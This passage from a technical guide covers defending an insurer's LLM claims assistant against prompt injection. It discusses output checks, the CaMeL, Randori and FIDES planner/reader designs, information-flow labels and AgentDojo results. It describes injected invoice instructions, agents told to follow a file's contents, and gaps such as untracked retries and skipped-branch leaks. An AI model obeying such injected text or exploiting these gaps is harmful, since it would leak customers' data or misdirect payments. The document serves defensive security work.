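The table shows an invented example. The model starts writing after 0.5 seconds and produces 60 tokens a second. The answer has 15 sentences of 20 tokens each. The check takes 0.2 seconds, about as long as the best open classifier took per prompt in the test by Waibl and colleagues.

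| How the application releases the answer | First words appear after | Last words appear after | What she may read before a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, with a check at the end | 0.5 s | 5.5 s | Everything |
| Sentence by sentence, after a check on each | 1.0 s | 5.7 s | Every sentence before the flagged one |
| All together, after one check | 5.7 s | 5.7 s | Nothing |

With a slower judge that takes one second, the first words would appear after 1.8 seconds in the second row and 6.5 seconds in the third.

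Releasing a 15-sentence answer one sentence at a time requires 15 checks instead of one. If each sentence has 20 tokens and each check reads the whole answer so far, the checks process 20 × (1 + 2 + … + 15) = 2,400 tokens instead of 300. They also can't detect an omission, such as a missing safety warning, until the answer is complete.

For answers about cover or safety, a wait of under six seconds is acceptable, and the application can show a progress message in the meantime. General explanations, such as how to fill in a form, can appear sentence by sentence. An action should always wait for the complete call, because an incomplete payment instruction is useless.

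Input checks don't have to add delay. OpenAI's moderation endpoint took 0.34 seconds per prompt in the same test. If the application runs it while the model is starting, the result arrives before the first token. When the check flags a request, the insurer pays for a little text that it throws away. Several checks can also run at the same time, so the customer waits only for the slowest.

### Separating the planner from the reader

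Even with all these checks, the model that reads the plumber's receipt also decides what to do next. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes Simon Willison's proposal to split this work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text directly. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values.

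Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built on this idea in CaMeL, a system they presented in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) outlines how it works.

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan.
2. The quarantined model extracts the information that the plan needs from untrusted text.
3. An interpreter carries out the plan, keeps track of where each value came from and checks the insurer's rules before each tool call.

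CaMeL's plans are short programs. If the customer asks the assistant to add the total on her invoice to her claim, the plan might look like this:

```
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")             untrusted
total   = ask_reader("total in euros", invoice)  untrusted
claim   = find_claim(logged_in_customer)       trusted
add_note(claim, total)
```

Suppose the invoice contains an instruction to email her record to the plumber. The quarantined model can't send email, and the plan has no step that does. An instruction to report €1,800 instead of €180 could still work, because the plan asks for a total. But the interpreter records that the total came from the invoice, so a rule can allow the total in a note and block it as a payment amount.

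*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* credits CaMeL with nearly eliminating attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Garby and colleagues found a much larger drop in completed tasks when they ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs with its rules off and 18 with them on. With Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 and 18. Garby and colleagues are promoting a rival design, and their sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for 18 of 48 runs extends from about 11% to 64%. But they cite a similar drop for TypeGuard, another system with strict rules, which fell from 15 to eight completed tasks out of 21 in a different part of AgentDojo.

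None of the 588 completed attack runs succeeded with the rules on, and five of 622 succeeded with them off. The separation alone therefore seems to have stopped almost every attack, partly because 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack required an action that the plan would never contain. However, the models might have rejected many of these attacks without CaMeL. The comparison includes no undefended agent, and according to Kurakin and colleagues, leading models have resisted such fixed attacks since autumn 2025.

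In two of the five successes, the plan itself undid the separation. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. This let whoever wrote the file choose the tool, which CaMeL was meant to prevent.

### Leaks in the interpreter

The interpreter protects data only if it tracks every way one value can affect another. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. In one case, placing an untrusted value inside longer text made the interpreter treat the result as trusted.

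CaMeL can also miss a leak when a program skips a step. Suppose a plan sets a marker to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL doesn't label the marker as secret. A later step can then send an email if the marker is still "rich", which tells the recipient that the balance is high. This leak is probably rare because it requires the privileged model to write a plan like this.

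CaMeL also retries when a plan fails, and its interpreter doesn't track the retry code. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, so an attacker could piece together the whole secret over many attempts. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, whose flexibility makes programs hard to analyse before they run and prevents strong guarantees.

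Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language to close such gaps and used proof-checking software to verify its guarantees. Their agent, Randori, first tests each plan on invented data, where it can retry without exposing the plan to a stranger's text. With its rules on, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL.

Much of Randori's flexibility comes from an exception called endorsement. The privileged model may mark a particular value as trusted before reading any untrusted data. Without endorsement, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

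The exception also allowed the only two successful attacks in 1,296 attack runs. In both, the user told the agent to pay according to a text file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Tracking can establish that the payment details came from the file, but not whether the file's contents can be trusted. The insurer would have the same problem if it let its assistant pay "whatever the invoice says".

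### Labelling data as it moves

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. FIDES plans one step at a time, so it can use trusted results from one step to choose the next.

FIDES attaches labels to data that record who could have written it and who may read it. When it combines two texts, anyone who could have written either could have influenced the result, but only people who may read both may read the result. Suppose the assistant summarises the customer's record and the fraud team's note, and the record includes a letter from her garage:

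writers = {insurer, garage} ∪ {insurer} = {insurer, garage}

readers = {customer, claims staff} ∩ {fraud team, claims staff} = {claims staff}

The assistant must not show this summary to the customer, because she isn't allowed to read it. It also can't use the summary to decide on a payment if the insurer doesn't trust the garage.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it under a name such as "letter 1" and gives the planning model only the name. The planner can pass the stored text to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract information from it. If the planner reads the text itself, FIDES treats everything it does afterwards as untrusted. Before each action, ordinary code checks the data's trust and access labels. An important action must be based on trusted data, and a message may go only to people allowed to read its contents.

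The planner can also limit the quarantined model to "yes" or "no". Such an answer carries one bit of information, too little to hold a hidden instruction, so a rule may let it influence an action. Someone could still gain money by manipulating the answer, though, if the question is "Has the plumber finished the repair?" and a "yes" releases the payment.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-4o, but left out the yes-or-no limit because few tasks needed it. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody attacked, and the number of injections that succeeded in a separate test. The averages weight the four areas equally.

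| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Basic agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES without rules | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES has a task completion rate about 8 percentage points higher than a basic agent under the same kind of rules, but its rate is 34 points lower than an unprotected agent's. Most of that loss, about 24 points, appears before the rules apply, because GPT-4o often handled the stored texts badly. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, did better, raising the share of completed travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Newer models may reduce the loss further.

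Some of the loss was intended, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and do what it said, which the rules exist to prevent. In another task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged the transactions by amount and date without opening their untrusted descriptions, and changed the password without breaking a rule. The rule kept a stranger's words from influencing the decision, but the agent used less information than a careful person would have.

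The zero in the last column depends partly on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked as untrusted every kind of data that any AgentDojo attack used. The insurer has no list of attacks and would have to work out where one could come from. A cheaper defence, in which a model removes unnecessary tools before the task begins, let through 20 injections, about as many as FIDES without rules.

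Even with correct labels, an email can make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, which FIDES may then send as ordinary content. FIDES also doesn't hide which actions the agent takes or how long they take, so an observer may infer something about the private data that influenced them.

### How much useful work the rules cost

FIDES can't determine which parts of a model's input influenced its answer, so it gives the answer the labels of everything the model read. This is safe but produces false alarms. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a competing tool, reports that FIDES raised an alarm in 94 of 140 test cases where no data had passed from the source to the action. FIDES also missed 23 of 40 cases in which data had influenced an action indirectly, through the choice of steps. The competing tool, whose makers ran the test, raised one false alarm and missed three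 cases. FIDES's developers don't claim that it stops indirect influence, so its false alarms are more informative than its misses.

Other designs have smaller reported losses. *Bounded Agents* (2026) applies its rules when the agent calls a tool and reports an 8.6 percentage point drop in task completion with Claude Sonnet 4.6. That figure relies on a simulated person who approves some of the actions that the rules would otherwise block. A real employee would be slower and might approve the wrong ones.

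How much useful work is lost also depends on how a developer divides tasks between agents. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an analysis that didn't run any language model, some features of the arrangement correlated with this loss at up to 0.96. Systems with more connections between their agents lost less. An insurer would have to test its own arrangement before relying on any of these figures.

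The claims assistant can use the main idea without adopting a whole system. A quarantined model can read receipts and letters and return only a few fields, such as the total, the date and the type of repair, so the model that writes the answer never receives the plumber's own words. But the assistant can then no longer explain what the customer's garage meant by "residual damp". When the customer asks about the wording of a letter, the application can let the answering model read it but switch off payments for the rest of that conversation.

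### Checks for the claims assistant

The table combines these choices for a version of the assistant that can also pay claims that staff have approved.

| Threat point | Check | What it catches | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's messages | Length and spending limits, then a classifier on the whole conversation | Oversized input and openly harmful requests | Disguised requests, and fraud spread over innocent questions |
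| Receipts and letters | Quarantined model that returns fixed fields; code that adds up the items | Most instructions to the assistant, and many misread totals | False receipts with a consistent total |
| Policy passages | Search limited to the edition in force | Last year's policy | Errors in the current edition, and exclusions the search doesn't return |
| Customer records | Access filter before the search, using the login | The neighbour's claim and the fraud team's note | Records with the wrong access label |
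| Figures in the answer | Code that inserts the excess from the database | Invented or outdated amounts | Wrong entries in the database |
| Advice in the answer | Judge model that compares it with the passages; fixed safety notices | Some unsupported claims, and missing warnings on known dangers | Errors the judge accepts, and dangers nobody listed |
| Web page | Escaping, no images from the model, links from a fixed list | Scripts, and data hidden in addresses | Misleading text that displays correctly |
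| Payment | Rule that compares the call with the login and the approved claim | Wrong customer, wrong amount and repeated payment | Claims that staff approved because of false evidence |
| Personal data in the answer | Comparison of names and claim numbers with what the customer may read | Most of other people's names and numbers | Descriptions that identify someone without a name |
| Traffic and logs | Complete answers padded to a standard length; short retention | Most clues from message sizes, and theft of old requests | Response times, and theft of recent requests |
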